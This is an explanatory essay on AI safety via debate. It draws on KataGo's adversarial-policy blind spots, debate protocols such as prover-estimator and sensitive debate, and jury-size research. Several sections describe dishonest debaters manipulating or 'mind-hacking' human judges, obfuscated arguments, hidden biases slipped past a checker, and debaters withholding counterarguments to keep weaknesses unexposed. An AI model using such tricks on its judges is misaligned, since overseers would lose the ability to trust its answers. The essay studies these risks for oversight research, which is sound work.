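Professionals' improvement went beyond memorising the programs' moves. About 60 per cent of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though 99 per cent of games no longer matched any earlier game by move 21.

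A natural experiment described in *Computers and chess masters* provides stronger evidence than the timing alone that AI caused the improvement. Korean players who lost access to the programs during army service did not improve significantly, while players who had access did. Go professionals have had years to learn and can test any idea on a program at home, whereas the debaters coached by an AI had only two sessions.

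In Lantz's interview with him in *go lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse describes a general lesson that players took from AI. Humans used to play standard opening sequences to the end, but they learned from the programs that a player can break off at almost any point if another part of the board matters more. The principle is easy to state, but it is hard to know when to apply it.

Go players have learned from AI but have not closed the gap with it. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero a rating of 5,185 and reports that no human has passed 3,900. By the usual rating formula, the best human would win about one game in 1,600 against it. When Shin Jinseo, the world's top player, met KataGo in July 2026, he started with an advantage of about 18 points. He lost the first game and won the next two. In the second game, he used a long opening sequence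 he had learned partly from KataGo.

Morse thinks Shin was better than KataGo at working out sequences of moves. His disadvantage was that after following two lines of play to the end, he often couldn't tell which resulting position was better. If Morse is right, this matters for debate, which relies on the judge being able to follow each step. A judge might follow every step in both debaters' arguments and still not know which side has the stronger case overall.

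### A simple blind spot in a superhuman program

KataGo also has weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained programs called adversaries to beat it. Only the adversary learned during this training, whereas both sides learn in ordinary self-play. Each adversary could query KataGo's neural network for its move in any position but had no access to the network's internal workings. The adversary trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it improved.

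The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. It beat KataGo 99.9 per cent of the time when KataGo played without searching ahead, and its training took 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. After the researchers programmed KataGo not to pass until passing could no longer change the result, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

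So they trained another adversary, which found a different trick. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99 per cent, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. This adversary beat KataGo in 97.3 per cent of games when KataGo searched enough positions to be superhuman, yet it lost to human amateurs. Its play exploited one particular weakness, as an altered image does when it fools a neural network, and was otherwise poor.

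KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions in which the trick was under way. This nearly stopped the original adversary from winning, but it began winning again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. The table compares results with different amounts of search.

| KataGo | Adversary | Positions KataGo searched per move | Games the adversary won |
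|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 |
| Original | Original | 1 million | 82% of 50 |
| Original | Original | 10 million | 72% of 50 |
| Trained against the trick | Original | 32 | 0 of 50 |
| Trained against the trick | Trained further | 4,096 | 47% of 400 |
| Trained against the trick | Trained further | 100,000 | 17.5% of 40 |

Searching 10 million positions takes more than an hour a move on good home hardware. Searching longer helped KataGo but didn't remove the blind spot, which is a reason not to rely on giving a debate judge plenty of time. The extra training made KataGo harder to beat, in that the adversary needed more computing power for each gain. Wang and colleagues think that much more training of this kind might make the attack require too much computing power to be practical. Morse says that volunteers still collect positions that KataGo misjudges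 so that its developers can train it on them.

People could understand the trick with the ring. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned it from the adversary's games. He then won more than 90 per cent of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo program without help from a computer. He won even after giving it a head start of nine stones, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. Other people used the trick to beat several other superhuman programs.

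If a human judge is like KataGo, a debater might not need a good argument to fool the judge, just as the adversary didn't need to be good at Go. A good record also doesn't rule out a weakness, as in the digit game. KataGo had played enormous numbers of games against itself, and professionals had studied with it for years, apparently without anyone exploiting its weakness.

KataGo's blind spot was obvious to people because they see the board differently. When humans share a blind spot, it might take another AI system to notice the mistake.

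### How persuasion differs from a game

The rules of Go determine who wins, so AlphaGo didn't have to convince Redmond or anyone else that move 37 was good. The rest of the game would show whether it was. If DeepMind had instead trained AlphaGo to make moves that commentators liked, it would have learned to avoid moves that looked like transmission errors. In a debate, the judge's opinion determines who wins. An honest debater could therefore lose with a correct but unfamiliar argument, though unlike AlphaGo it could try to explain itself.

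Strong game play also has a different goal from persuasion. Schut and colleagues note that AlphaZero looks for the best move against a perfect opponent, while human players sometimes choose a slightly worse move because they expect a human opponent to make a mistake. Move 37 was good whether or not Lee misunderstood it. A debater gains nothing from an argument that only a perfect judge would accept, so its training would favour whatever works on the actual judge. The attack on KataGo is therefore a closer parallel to debate than AlphaGo's victory.

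KataGo's handicap mode is another close parallel. Morse explains that the developers trained one version of KataGo against another that could search fewer moves ahead. The stronger version learned aggressive moves that a better opponent could refute but a weaker one probably couldn't. It learned to exploit a gap in ability because its training included one, and debate training also includes a gap between the debaters and the judge.

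Practice with human judges would also be far slower. At ten minutes a verdict, matching the 30 million games behind AlphaGo's second network would take 5 million hours, or about 2,500 years of full-time work. Human verdicts would be less consistent than the rules of Go, because two judges may disagree about the same debate and a judge who has been fooled once may be more careful next time.

A learned judge would make it easier for debaters to practise, but tricks that work on it might not work on people. The KataGo results suggest how much less effective the tricks could become. When Wang and colleagues tried their adversary on two other superhuman programs without further training, it won only 6.1 per cent of games against one and 3.5 per cent against the other. Yet people who understood the trick could adapt it and beat the same programs. Similarly, a debater might be more likely to fool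 human judges if it had learned why certain sentences fool the learned judge, rather than only which ones do.

In mathematics, people can benefit from unforeseen strategies with much less danger. Hassabis describes AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that combines language models with AlphaZero's methods to prove statements in a formal language. A computer can check every step of such a proof, so a strange proof is as safe to accept as an ordinary one. Several proofs that AI systems found in 2026 relied on new constructions, and mathematicians could trust them for the same reason.

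People still have to make sure the formal statement means what they think it means, but that is usually far easier than following the proof. If two debaters disagree about whether a new drug is worth its side effects, a computer might check their arithmetic, but a person would still have to decide who was right.

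## Whether an equally strong opponent can expose a strategy the judge cannot see

The main reply to the worry about alien strategies is that a debate judge would have help from a second debater, as able as the first, which could win by exposing what the first was doing. KataGo had no such help when the adversary surrounded its ring of stones. The reply holds only if the opponent notices the trick, gains something by exposing it and convinces a judge who can't see it unaided.

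### How the 2018 proposal guards the judge

Irving and colleagues accepted that a sufficiently capable and hostile AI system might use text alone to talk a person into doing something dangerous, which they called a "mind hack". They thought a single short sentence was unlikely to be enough. If the rules allow only short statements, Alice has to spread her attempt over several, and Bob can speak between them and win by pointing out what she is trying to do.

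This depends on Bob recognising the attempt before it succeeds. Irving and colleagues suggested that early successes might be easy to detect. For example, a debater learning to hack the judge's mind might suddenly start winning every debate in which it spoke first. Detection would not help if the first success let the system escape human control. They also worried that debaters that had become honest might lose the ability to refute lies, so one could go back to lying and win for a while.

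Self-play is meant to keep Alice from becoming so strong that Bob can't refute her lies. To make lying even harder, Irving and colleagues suggested letting each debater read the other's internal calculations from earlier turns. They thought this would make an intentional lie trivial to discover but not necessarily to refute, so Bob might know that Alice was lying and be unable to show the judge.

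### The visitor to 1800

In 2022, the AI safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Rohin Shah argued online about how much an opponent can achieve. Hobbhahn imagined a time traveller who has to convince a judge in 1800 that she played Fortnite, an online video game, before she set out. Her opponent knows as much as she does and denies that she played it. The judge has never heard of computers or the internet. Hobbhahn argued that the traveller would have far too much to explain, and that the judge might never understand some of the ideas, however long she took.

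Shah replied that the judge doesn't need to understand all of it. A full justification might contain 2^1000 separate claims, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, but a debate follows only one path through them. If the opponent denies that electricity exists, the dispute might narrow to whether two balloons rubbed on hair push each other slightly apart, which the judge can test. The opponent gets only one attempt, so if it fails, the judge has some reason to trust the rest of the other debater's case, as in the holiday example.

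Hobbhahn gave up most of the original objections. One was that a simple false explanation would beat a complicated true one. Shah answered that the opponent could point out a false implication of the simple explanation. Another was that judges might be careless or partial, which matters less if the judge is a safety researcher who badly wants the right answer. Shah conceded that debate would fail with dogs as judges, and that it would also fail with human judges if AI systems knew things that people couldn't grasp even with unlimited time.

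They argued longest about deception. Hobbhahn imagined that current physics was fundamentally wrong and that both debaters knew it. The liar could rely on the physics the judge already believed, while the honest debater would have to teach a new theory. Shah agreed that a short debate would favor the liar. Hobbhahn came to think that refuting a lie is easier than it first seemed, because the honest debater can start by pointing out inconsistencies in the old theory and introduce the new one gradually. They eventually agreed that debate depends on the 2018 paper's central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but didn't settle whether this is true with human judges.

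The balloons settle the dispute because the judge can trust his own eyes. But an alien strategy might affect the judgment he would use to check a claim. The traveller would then need a demonstration that the judge could still assess correctly despite the strategy.

### A model of tricks and exposure

A simple model shows how effective exposure would have to be. It is only an illustration, and its numbers don't come from any experiment. If p is the probability that the honest side wins, let

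log(p / (1 − p)) = t + b(x_honest − x_dishonest).

The left side is the log-odds of the honest debater winning, which is zero when both debaters have an even chance. On the right, t is the advantage of defending the truth, b is the strength of a trick, and each x is how much that debater uses the trick, from 0 to 1. The table uses t = 1 and b = 2.

| Honest side uses the trick | Dishonest side uses the trick | Log-odds | Honest side wins |
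|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1 | 73% |
| No | Yes | −1 | 27% |
| Yes | No | 3 | 95% |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 73% |

A debater wins more often by using the trick, whatever the other side does, so self-play would teach both sides to use it. The effects then cancel out even if the judge never notices the trick, and the honest side wins as often as it would if the trick didn't exist.

Now suppose that only the liar can use the trick, and that the honest side's warning removes a fraction e of its force. The honest side's log-odds of winning become 1 − 2(1 − e), so it wins most debates only if e is more than one half. If the warning removes three quarters of the trick's force, the honest side wins 62 per cent of debates. It wins the original 73 per cent only if the warning removes all of it.

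In general, the warning must remove more than 1 − t/b of the trick's force. For a trick twice as strong, with b = 4, that is 75 per cent. If b is smaller than t, the honest side wins most debates without any warning. The familiar tricks in the detective stories moved verdicts by 8.6 points, which corresponds to a b of about 0.35. But judges of those stories did no better than chance, so t was close to zero. In that case, the liar wins most debates even with a weak trick, if only the liar uses it.

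A trick can favour one side even when both debaters use it fully. For example, one that exploits people's reluctance to believe strange things helps whichever side has the more ordinary answer. If its strength is 3 for the liar and 1 for the honest side, the log-odds of an honest win are 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, and the honest side wins 27 per cent of the time. Tricks on both sides might also distract the judge from the evidence. If they cancelled each other but lowered t from 1 to 0.2, the honest side would win 55 per cent of debates.

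A dishonest debater can also falsely accuse its opponent of manipulation, and a judge who can't see the tricks can't check either side's accusation. Similarly, opposing experts in court made jurors doubt good and bad science alike. The honest debater might do better to counter the trick without explaining it. If the trick depends on exact wording or order, restating the argument differently could remove its effect. But the judge would already have read the original unless the rules let the opponent restate each speech first.

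### Mistakes that neither debater can find

So far, the honest debater has known what the dishonest debater was doing. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a case in which the honest debater doesn't. The researchers had people debate physics questions under the 2018 rules, with one side defending a wrong answer. The dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them.

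| What the dishonest debater did | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| Avoided precise answers and steered away from weak points | Both sides state explicit claims, and each round takes up one disputed claim |
| Made true claims that misled when put together | The opponent may dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Changed the meaning of an ambiguous statement later on | The opponent may question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement |
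| Kept returning to the same question | Choosing where the debate goes next costs points |

Barnes and Christiano also had to change the scoring so that it measured how accurate the debaters' probabilities were. Suppose the honest debater says that something is 98 per cent likely and the liar says 99.99 per cent. If the judge picked whoever looked closer to the truth afterwards, the liar would win 98 per cent of the time.

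People can recognise all these tricks, and new rules could deal with them. The researchers had no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument is long, and both debaters know its conclusion is wrong, but neither can find the mistake.

The liar builds such an argument by picking a claim that is probably true if the liar's answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The liar asserts this claim, says that it supports the answer, and then defends the claim in the same way with another claim. After many repetitions, the liar has either arrived at something true or assumed enough false things to defend almost any conclusion. The liar does not need to know which claims are false.

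The honest debater can say only that there is a mistake somewhere. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, checking 50 of them at random will find the mistake 5 per cent of the time. A dishonest debater attacking a sound argument can also claim that it contains a mistake without saying where, so the judge sees almost the same thing in both cases.

Barnes and Christiano looked for something that would distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones. Obfuscated arguments are long and depend on every step, but the honest arguments about the same physics questions shared both features. Two of the honest arguments had about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a single step to side with the honest debater on it.

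An equally strong opponent doesn't solve this problem, because both debaters lack the same piece of knowledge. Even an expert who knows the right answer may not be able to find the mistake. Experts often rely on experience and intuition, so an argument that a layperson can follow may have little in common with how the expert reached the answer.

Anyone can understand how an obfuscated argument works, so it is not an alien strategy. But an alien strategy could put the opponent in the same position. Training teaches a debater which speeches win, but not necessarily why. If a speech misled the judge because of a detail that neither copy of the network had identified, Bob might know that the judge was about to make a mistake but be unable to say what in the speech was misleading.

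### Making the first debater find the mistake

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) proposed a different division of labour. Alice, the prover, breaks her answer into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true, not say which one is false. Alice then has to choose a claim and say whether his estimate is too high or too low. She breaks that claim up in turn, and the process continues until a person checks the last one.

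Suppose Alice makes ten claims and one is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob says each is 90 per cent likely to be true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob's estimate is wrong by only 10 percentage points. If she hides a mistake in the same way in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. Her reward is proportional to Bob's error, so she gains very little. Under the older rules, Bob lost if nobody could find the mistake, but now Alice loses.

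Bob can't win just by doubting everything. If Alice is honest and knows the answers, she can pick a claim he has doubted and say his estimate is too low. The rewards grow from round to round, so what she earns when a person finally confirms her claim outweighs all her earlier losses.

This works only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the claims can't greatly change the conclusion. Suppose she argues that a drug works because two thirds of the studies say so. A sixth of the studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. An argument that needs every one of 100 steps to be right is much more fragile, because a 1 per cent doubt about each step can be enough to undermine the conclusion. Bob can defeat such an argument even when it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the rules, although they reject some good arguments,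 still don't reward false ones.

Alice also has to divide her argument into only a few parts at a time, because the bound on Bob's computing time includes a factor of q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims in each round. That factor is 1,536 for three claims and about 11 billion for ten. The guarantee against lying holds on average over many questions rather than for each one. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected the definition of stability, which had caused an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.

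### Newer rules for debate

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplified the procedure. Alice breaks her claim into parts and says which parts are true. Bob can object that the argument depends too delicately on individual parts, and if he is right, Alice loses. If he does not object, he picks a part at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that part.

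For example, Alice says that a statistical assumption is sound because most published papers support it, and she claims that two thirds do. If in fact no more than half do, she is wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob picks at random one of the papers she says are on her side, his chance of picking one she is wrong about is at least (1/6) ÷ (2/3), or one in four. If she had claimed only 50 papers out of 99, a single error could change the result, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. He can object to an argument that depends on such a small margin.

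If the debate goes through three such levels, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 (4³) chance of catching a false claim. With about 190 repetitions, he would catch it 95 per cent of the time, whereas checking every branch, with 99 parts at each level, would take 970,299 checks. Honesty is the best strategy for each debater on every question, whatever the other does. Bob only needs to understand how the parts fit together, even if he can't tell which part is false.

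Counting papers is a poor guide to the truth if many of them rely on the same faulty data. Bowkis and colleagues warn that existing forms of debate may fail because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, question whether developers can count on having two equally able debaters, one of them truthful. They designed proofs that let an AI system convince a checker without an opponent. People must be able, in principle, to settle the question by a fixed procedure involving many small human judgments, and the result must stay the same even if a small share of those judgments are wrong. The checker can then test a sample of those judgments. This removes the need to match the debaters, but it still relies on a person to make the sampled judgments correctly.

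An equally strong opponent may also have no reason to object. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes an imagined debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice truthfully argues that it is, but she picks her evidence so that the judge also suspects neglected maintenance. The verdict is right, and her opponent, Bob, gains nothing by objecting.

In the mathematical version by Holland and colleagues, Alice reports a probability at each step of a long calculation and Bob checks it by sampling. Because sampling is inexact, he has to let small differences pass. Alice can therefore shift every report slightly without hurting her chance of winning, and the hidden message adds up over many steps. As a partial remedy, they let Bob challenge her average deviation over a series of recent steps. Checking 100 steps together can reveal a persistent bias about a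 tenth the size of the smallest one detectable from a single step, but it takes the judge more work. If a debater could use this freedom to change how the judge thinks, it might gain nothing in the current debate but make the judge easier to mislead in later ones.

Most of this theory assumes that the debaters' advantage comes from how much they can compute. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that it is at least as likely to come from what they have learned about the world. Barnes and Christiano had made a related distinction between knowledge reached through step-by-step reasoning, which debate is designed to check, and knowledge generalised from many examples. An AI system might recognise a misleading speech from the examples it has learned from, as a doctor recognises a familiar disease at a glance, and have no argument to give the judge.

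### What the proofs assume about the judge

Like the 2018 theorem, these proofs count whatever the person at the end of the debate decides as correct. But Alice writes the claims this person checks. If she can word the last one so that people wrongly accept it, the proofs count that wrong decision as correct.

Buhl and colleagues explicitly assume that human judges reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that reach them. The assumption is part of their safety case sketch, which outlines how a developer might argue that a particular AI system is safe. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and is only somewhat better than people. Random errors should average out over training, so they worry about systematic errors, such as those caused by claims that play on biases or emotions.

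A developer could look for such errors by running trial debates. In mathematics, researchers can compare verdicts with known answers, but judges who do well there may not do well elsewhere. On questions without known answers, researchers can check whether judges show known biases. Buhl and colleagues admit that there may also be biases "we are unaware of", and that nobody knows how low the error rate has to be. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the argument to establish, and they don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety case along these lines.

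Buhl and colleagues also describe how the opponent could fail the judge on purpose. A debater might avoid certain good counterarguments during training to keep people from learning about them. If both copies did this, a weakness in human judgment could go unmentioned even though either copy could win by exposing it. Developers would need evidence that the debaters weren't withholding arguments, and Buhl and colleagues say nobody knows how to get it reliably. One idea is to keep training Bob while Alice stays fixed. If Alice's results barely get worse, that is some evidence that she had been playing as well as she could.

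*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a way for Bob to deal with a weakness that he can't make the judge see. He may overrule the judge on a small share of questions, say one per cent, without persuading anyone that those answers are wrong. Alice wins only if her argument survives whichever answers he changes. This is the theory's most direct protection against alien strategies, because it works even if the judge never understands what went wrong.

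The proposal has two serious difficulties. One is deciding what the one per cent is a share of. If it is a share of the questions people ordinarily face, debaters could steer nearly every dispute towards the questions people get wrong, as described earlier, but Bob could then overrule all of those wrong answers. However, he could also overrule the correct answers that a sound argument depends on. In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai pointed out that the answers relevant to any one question may be a tiny fraction of all possible answers, so Bob could overrule every one of them.

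Wei Dai also asked how anyone could measure the share of questions people get wrong when no one knows the right answers. One reply was that a larger team with more time could produce better answers for comparison. Another was to raise Bob's allowance until the AI system stops making useful progress, then lower it a little. Developers would then know how much protection they can add while the system still makes useful progress, but not whether that protection is enough.

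## Larger juries and mixed panels of judges as protection

Having several people decide can protect against a weakness that a single judge can't see, and it is an older method than letting the opponent overrule the judge. English and American courts have relied on juries of twelve for centuries. A trick that fools one person may not fool the next, but a group helps less if its members tend to make the same mistakes.

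### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how often a majority vote gives the right answer. Suppose an odd number of judges, n, choose between two answers, and each is right with probability p. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that one judge's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely. The majority is then right with probability

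P(n) = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), added up for every k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

Here k is the number of judges who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges from n. If three judges are each right 70 per cent of the time, all three are right in 34.3 per cent of cases and exactly two in 44.1 per cent, so the majority is right in 78.4 per cent. With eleven such judges, the majority is right in 92 per cent.

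Under Condorcet's jury theorem, as a panel grows, its majority becomes almost certain to be right if each judge's probability p of being right is above one half, and almost certain to be wrong if p is below one half.

### What a shared trick does to a panel

Suppose that in 20 per cent of debates a trick cuts every judge's chance of being right from 70 to 30 per cent. A majority of eleven judges then reaches the right verdict in 92 per cent of debates without the trick but only 8 per cent of those with it, or 75 per cent overall. A larger panel does better on debates without the trick and even worse on those with it, so its overall accuracy cannot exceed 80 per cent.

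If each judge instead has a separate 20 per cent chance of being affected by the trick, each is right 62 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent again.

| Judges | No trick | Trick hits all judges at once | Trick hits each judge separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 62% | 62% |
| 3 | 78% | 67% | 68% |
| 11 | 92% | 75% | 80% |
| 51 | Over 99% | 80% | 96% |
| 101 | Over 99% | 80% | 99% |

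A single judge does equally well in the last two columns, so testing judges one at a time can't show which kind of trick a debater is using. Several judges have to decide the same debates so that researchers can see whether the judges get the same ones wrong.

Mistakes that coincide because judges share a weakness are called correlated errors, and even a small correlation matters. In the example where the trick hits everyone at once, the correlation between any two judges' results is only about 0.11. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges whose votes would vary as much from debate to debate, where ρ is the correlation:

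n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Eleven judges count as about five, a hundred count as between eight and nine, and no number of judges counts as more than about nine.

Requiring a larger majority doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a panel of eleven judges gives a verdict only when at least nine agree. If the trick affects each judge separately, 97 per cent of the verdicts are right, but if it affects all of them at once, only 80 per cent are, because the judges then agree on the wrong answer as readily as they would otherwise have agreed on the right one. In both cases the panel reaches no verdict in most debates.

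A panel can still resist a weak trick that affects every judge, but on hard questions it can magnify the trick's effect. The tricks in the detective stories moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points. If such a trick lowered every judge's accuracy from 70 to 61.4 per cent, a majority of 101 judges would still be right 99 per cent of the time. If the question were harder and the judges started at 55 per cent, the same trick would lower them to 46.4 per cent, and the panel's accuracy would fall from 84 to 23 per cent.

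A panel protects against the personal weaknesses of individual judges, but not against a weakness that all humans share and that is strong enough to make most of them decide wrongly. The image experiments suggest that people share some weaknesses, though mostly very slight ones.

### What larger juries do differently

Unlike Condorcet's judges, real jurors talk before they decide. Discussion makes their votes less independent, but it also lets one juror correct the others.

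In *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Jury Size*, Saks and Marti (1997) combined 17 studies that compared juries of six with juries of twelve, covering 2,061 juries and about 15,000 jurors. The larger juries were more likely to include members of minority groups, deliberated longer and failed to reach a verdict more often. They may also have remembered the testimony more accurately. None of these findings shows that larger juries reached the right verdict more often.

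Saks and eleven other academics have since summarised the research in *Brief of Steven G. Calabresi, Shari S. Diamond, Phoebe C. Ellsworth*, for a case now before the US Supreme Court. They support the side that wants twelve jurors, and they treat better memory as an established advantage of larger juries. They also acknowledge that members of smaller groups share the speaking time more evenly.

One argument for twelve-person juries is that they are more likely than smaller ones to include members of a minority. If one person in ten belongs to a minority, a randomly chosen jury of twelve has a 72 per cent chance of including at least one member, and a jury of six has a 47 per cent chance. Lawyers and judges remove some potential jurors, so real juries are not random samples, but the difference remains. In 277 civil trials in Cook County, Illinois, 28.1 per cent of six-person juries had no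 Black members, compared with 2.1 per cent of twelve-person juries.

The same arithmetic applies to people who can see through a trick. If one person in ten can, a panel of twelve judges will probably include at least one of them. Adding judges can't help against a trick that fools everyone.

One immune juror may not be enough. In Solomon Asch's experiments on group pressure, people resisted a majority much better with one ally than alone, and the size of the majority made little difference. Kalven and Zeisel found that jurors who held out to the end seemed to need an ally at the start. If one person in ten is immune, a jury of twelve has a 34 per cent chance of including at least two immune jurors, and a jury of six has an 11 per cent chance.

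Larger juries are also more predictable. Calabresi and colleagues cite a calculation in which more than two thirds of twelve-person juries would award damages close to the community's average award, compared with half of six-person juries. Six-person juries would be four times as likely to award an extreme amount. But the community's average may be wrong. When judges heard that a plaintiff would settle for $10 million, their average award nearly tripled. A larger jury that had heard the same demand would come closer to the inflated average.

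### Does diversity make juries more accurate?

If people with similar backgrounds share some weaknesses, a varied jury might do better than a uniform one of the same size. *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making* (Sommers, 2006) tested racial diversity with six-person mock juries that were either all White or had four White and two Black members. Each jury watched a summary of a sexual assault trial with a Black defendant and then deliberated. The mixed juries talked for longer, covered more of the facts and made fewer factual mistakes.

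Black jurors' contributions didn't fully explain the difference, because white jurors also raised more facts and made fewer errors when they served on a mixed jury. The jury's composition seems to have made them more careful. That care would help against tricks that depend on inattention, but less against weaknesses that persist even when people think carefully, as anchoring seems to in experienced judges.

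Researchers can't easily measure the accuracy of real verdicts, so some use computer models. In Grim, Singer and colleagues' *How Diversity Helps Jury Decisions*, each simulated case has 100 "reasons", each supporting either guilt or innocence with a strength between 0 and 1. The correct verdict is the side with the greater total strength. Each of the twelve jurors starts with 15 reasons and forms a view by adding up the strengths on each side and comparing the totals. A juror with three reasons of strength 0.2 and one of 0.05 for guilt, and one of 0.35 for innocence, leans towards guilt by 0.3. At each step, a randomly chosen juror tells the others one reason, until everyone agrees.

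Grim and colleagues divided simulated jurors into two groups. Both groups had access to half of the reasons. From the other half, one group could start only with reasons for guilt and the other only with reasons for innocence. Across 10,000 runs for each mixture, juries with equal numbers from both groups reached the correct verdict most often. When the evidence for innocence was much stronger, a jury needed only about a quarter of its members from the group with access to the additional reasons for innocence.

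These simulated jurors can lack information, but they all give a reason its true strength as soon as they hear it. An alien strategy would instead make all twelve jurors give the same reason too much weight, and discussion would only spread the mistake. The model supports diversity as a remedy for missing facts, but it doesn't address shared errors of judgment.

One of its results may still be useful for panels of judges. Juries sometimes did better when communication between the two groups was limited. A debate panel could apply this by having judges record a verdict before they talk to each other. The organisers would then know how many judges the debaters had persuaded and how many had followed their colleagues.

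### When more jurors make a jury worse

Condorcet's theorem concerns majority votes, but American juries must be unanimous to convict someone of a serious crime. Parisi and Singh (2025) argue in *Juries in flux* that under this rule a larger jury is less likely to reach a verdict and less accurate overall, because the correct convictions it loses outweigh the errors it prevents.

In a simplified example, each juror independently votes to convict a guilty defendant 95 per cent of the time and an innocent one 30 per cent of the time. If the verdict must be unanimous, six jurors convict the guilty defendant in 74 per cent of cases and twelve in 54 per cent. Six convict the innocent defendant in about 0.07 per cent of cases, and twelve almost never do. Doubling the jury lowers the rate of correct convictions by about 20 percentage points and the rate of wrongful ones by less than a tenth of a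 point.

Assuming that jurors vote independently makes unanimity look harder to reach than it is, since real jurors discuss the case and often change their minds. In Grim and colleagues' model, where discussion continues until everyone agrees, hung juries almost never occur and unanimous juries are the most accurate. The result also depends on what happens after a hung jury, because, as Parisi and Singh point out, the defendant in effect goes free if prosecutors don't retry the case.

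Both models leave out tricks that work on everyone. If misleading testimony made each juror 90 per cent likely to convict an innocent defendant, six independent jurors would all vote guilty 53 per cent of the time, and twelve would 28 per cent of the time. Requiring unanimity gives some protection here because one dissenter can stop a conviction. A debate panel could use a similar rule, but many debates would then end without a winner.

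One of the paper's two authors was a consulting expert for Florida's attorney general in an earlier case about jury size, though Parisi and Singh say that the paper's views are their own. Parisi has also filed a brief in the case now before the Supreme Court.

### Why the Supreme Court accepted six jurors but not five

The Sixth Amendment guarantees a trial by jury without specifying the number of jurors. In 1898, the Supreme Court held that a jury meant twelve people, as it had in English law. In *Williams v. Florida* (1970), the Court reversed that position by seven votes to one. It called the number twelve a "historical accident" (Smith and Saks, 2008, *In Honor of Walter O. Weyrauch*) and asked whether six jurors could do the same job.

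The Court decided that they could, citing "experiments" that had found no discernible difference in results. Calabresi and colleagues looked up all six sources it cited for this claim.

| Source | What it contained |
|---|---|
| Tamm (1962) | One judge's impressions of five-person juries in property cases |
| Wiehl (1968) | A quotation of someone else's opinion |
| Cronin (1958) | The impressions of a court clerk and three lawyers |
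| A 1958 journal item | A summary of Cronin |
| A 1966 bulletin | An announcement of a future test |
| Phillips (1956) | A discussion of how much money smaller juries might save |

The Court also assumed that one juror facing five could resist the majority as well as two facing ten. The research it cited, including Asch's, had found that a lone dissenter is less able to resist than one with an ally.

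Georgia then tried juries of five. In *Ballew v. Georgia* (1978), every justice agreed that five was too few, but they disagreed about why. Justice Blackmun reviewed studies showing the drawbacks of small juries. Most of the studies had compared six jurors with twelve, so they were better evidence against juries of six than for a line between six and five. Justice Powell, joined by two others, wrote that "a line has to be drawn somewhere".

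Condorcet's formula doesn't justify drawing the line between five and six either. Six independent judges who settle ties by tossing a coin are right exactly as often as five. If each judge is right 70 per cent of the time, a panel of either size is right 84 per cent of the time, and a panel of twelve is right 92 per cent of the time.

The Court may now reconsider *Williams* in the case of Hamed Kian, a Florida chiropractor convicted by a six-person jury of practising with a suspended licence. As Sherman (2026) reports in *Supreme Court will decide whether criminal cases must have 12 jurors*, Kian's lawyers argue that "jury" could only have meant twelve people when the Sixth Amendment took effect in 1791. Florida replies that overruling *Williams* would endanger thousands of convictions in six states.

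The Court agreed on 15 June 2026 to hear the case but has not yet decided it. The Supreme Court docket *Hamed Kian, Petitioner v. Florida* (2026) lists oral argument for 13 January 2027. A ruling for Kian might provide little evidence of how well small juries work, because his lawyers rely mainly on history and ask the Court not to adapt the right to "latter-day social science views".

### Panels of human judges in AI debate

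The 2018 debate proposal allows for several human judges who decide by majority vote. In training, there is less need for a panel to correct random mistakes, because a debater learns from thousands of verdicts and independent errors tend to average out across them even with one judge per debate. With eleven judges per debate, the same budget would also pay for only one eleventh as many debates.

A majority vote changes which tricks are worth learning. A trick that works on one person in five can help a debater facing a single judge, but with eleven judges it rarely changes the result on its own unless the vote is close. A trick that works on nearly everyone remains just as useful. Training debaters against a panel would therefore discourage tricks that exploit personal weaknesses but still reward those that exploit shared ones.

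Choosing judges from different countries, professions and age groups should reduce the errors that come from a common upbringing or education, but it can't remove a weakness that comes from how human attention or memory works. Varying what the judges see might help more. For instance, half the panel could read the arguments in a different order, which would expose a trick that depends on the order. This works only if the organisers vary the feature the trick relies on.

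### Panels of AI judges

Developers already use language models to grade other models' answers, and some use several at once. Verga and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, compared one large model with a panel of three smaller ones from different developers. The panel agreed better with human grades, was less biased towards a judge's own family of models and cost less than one seventh as much.

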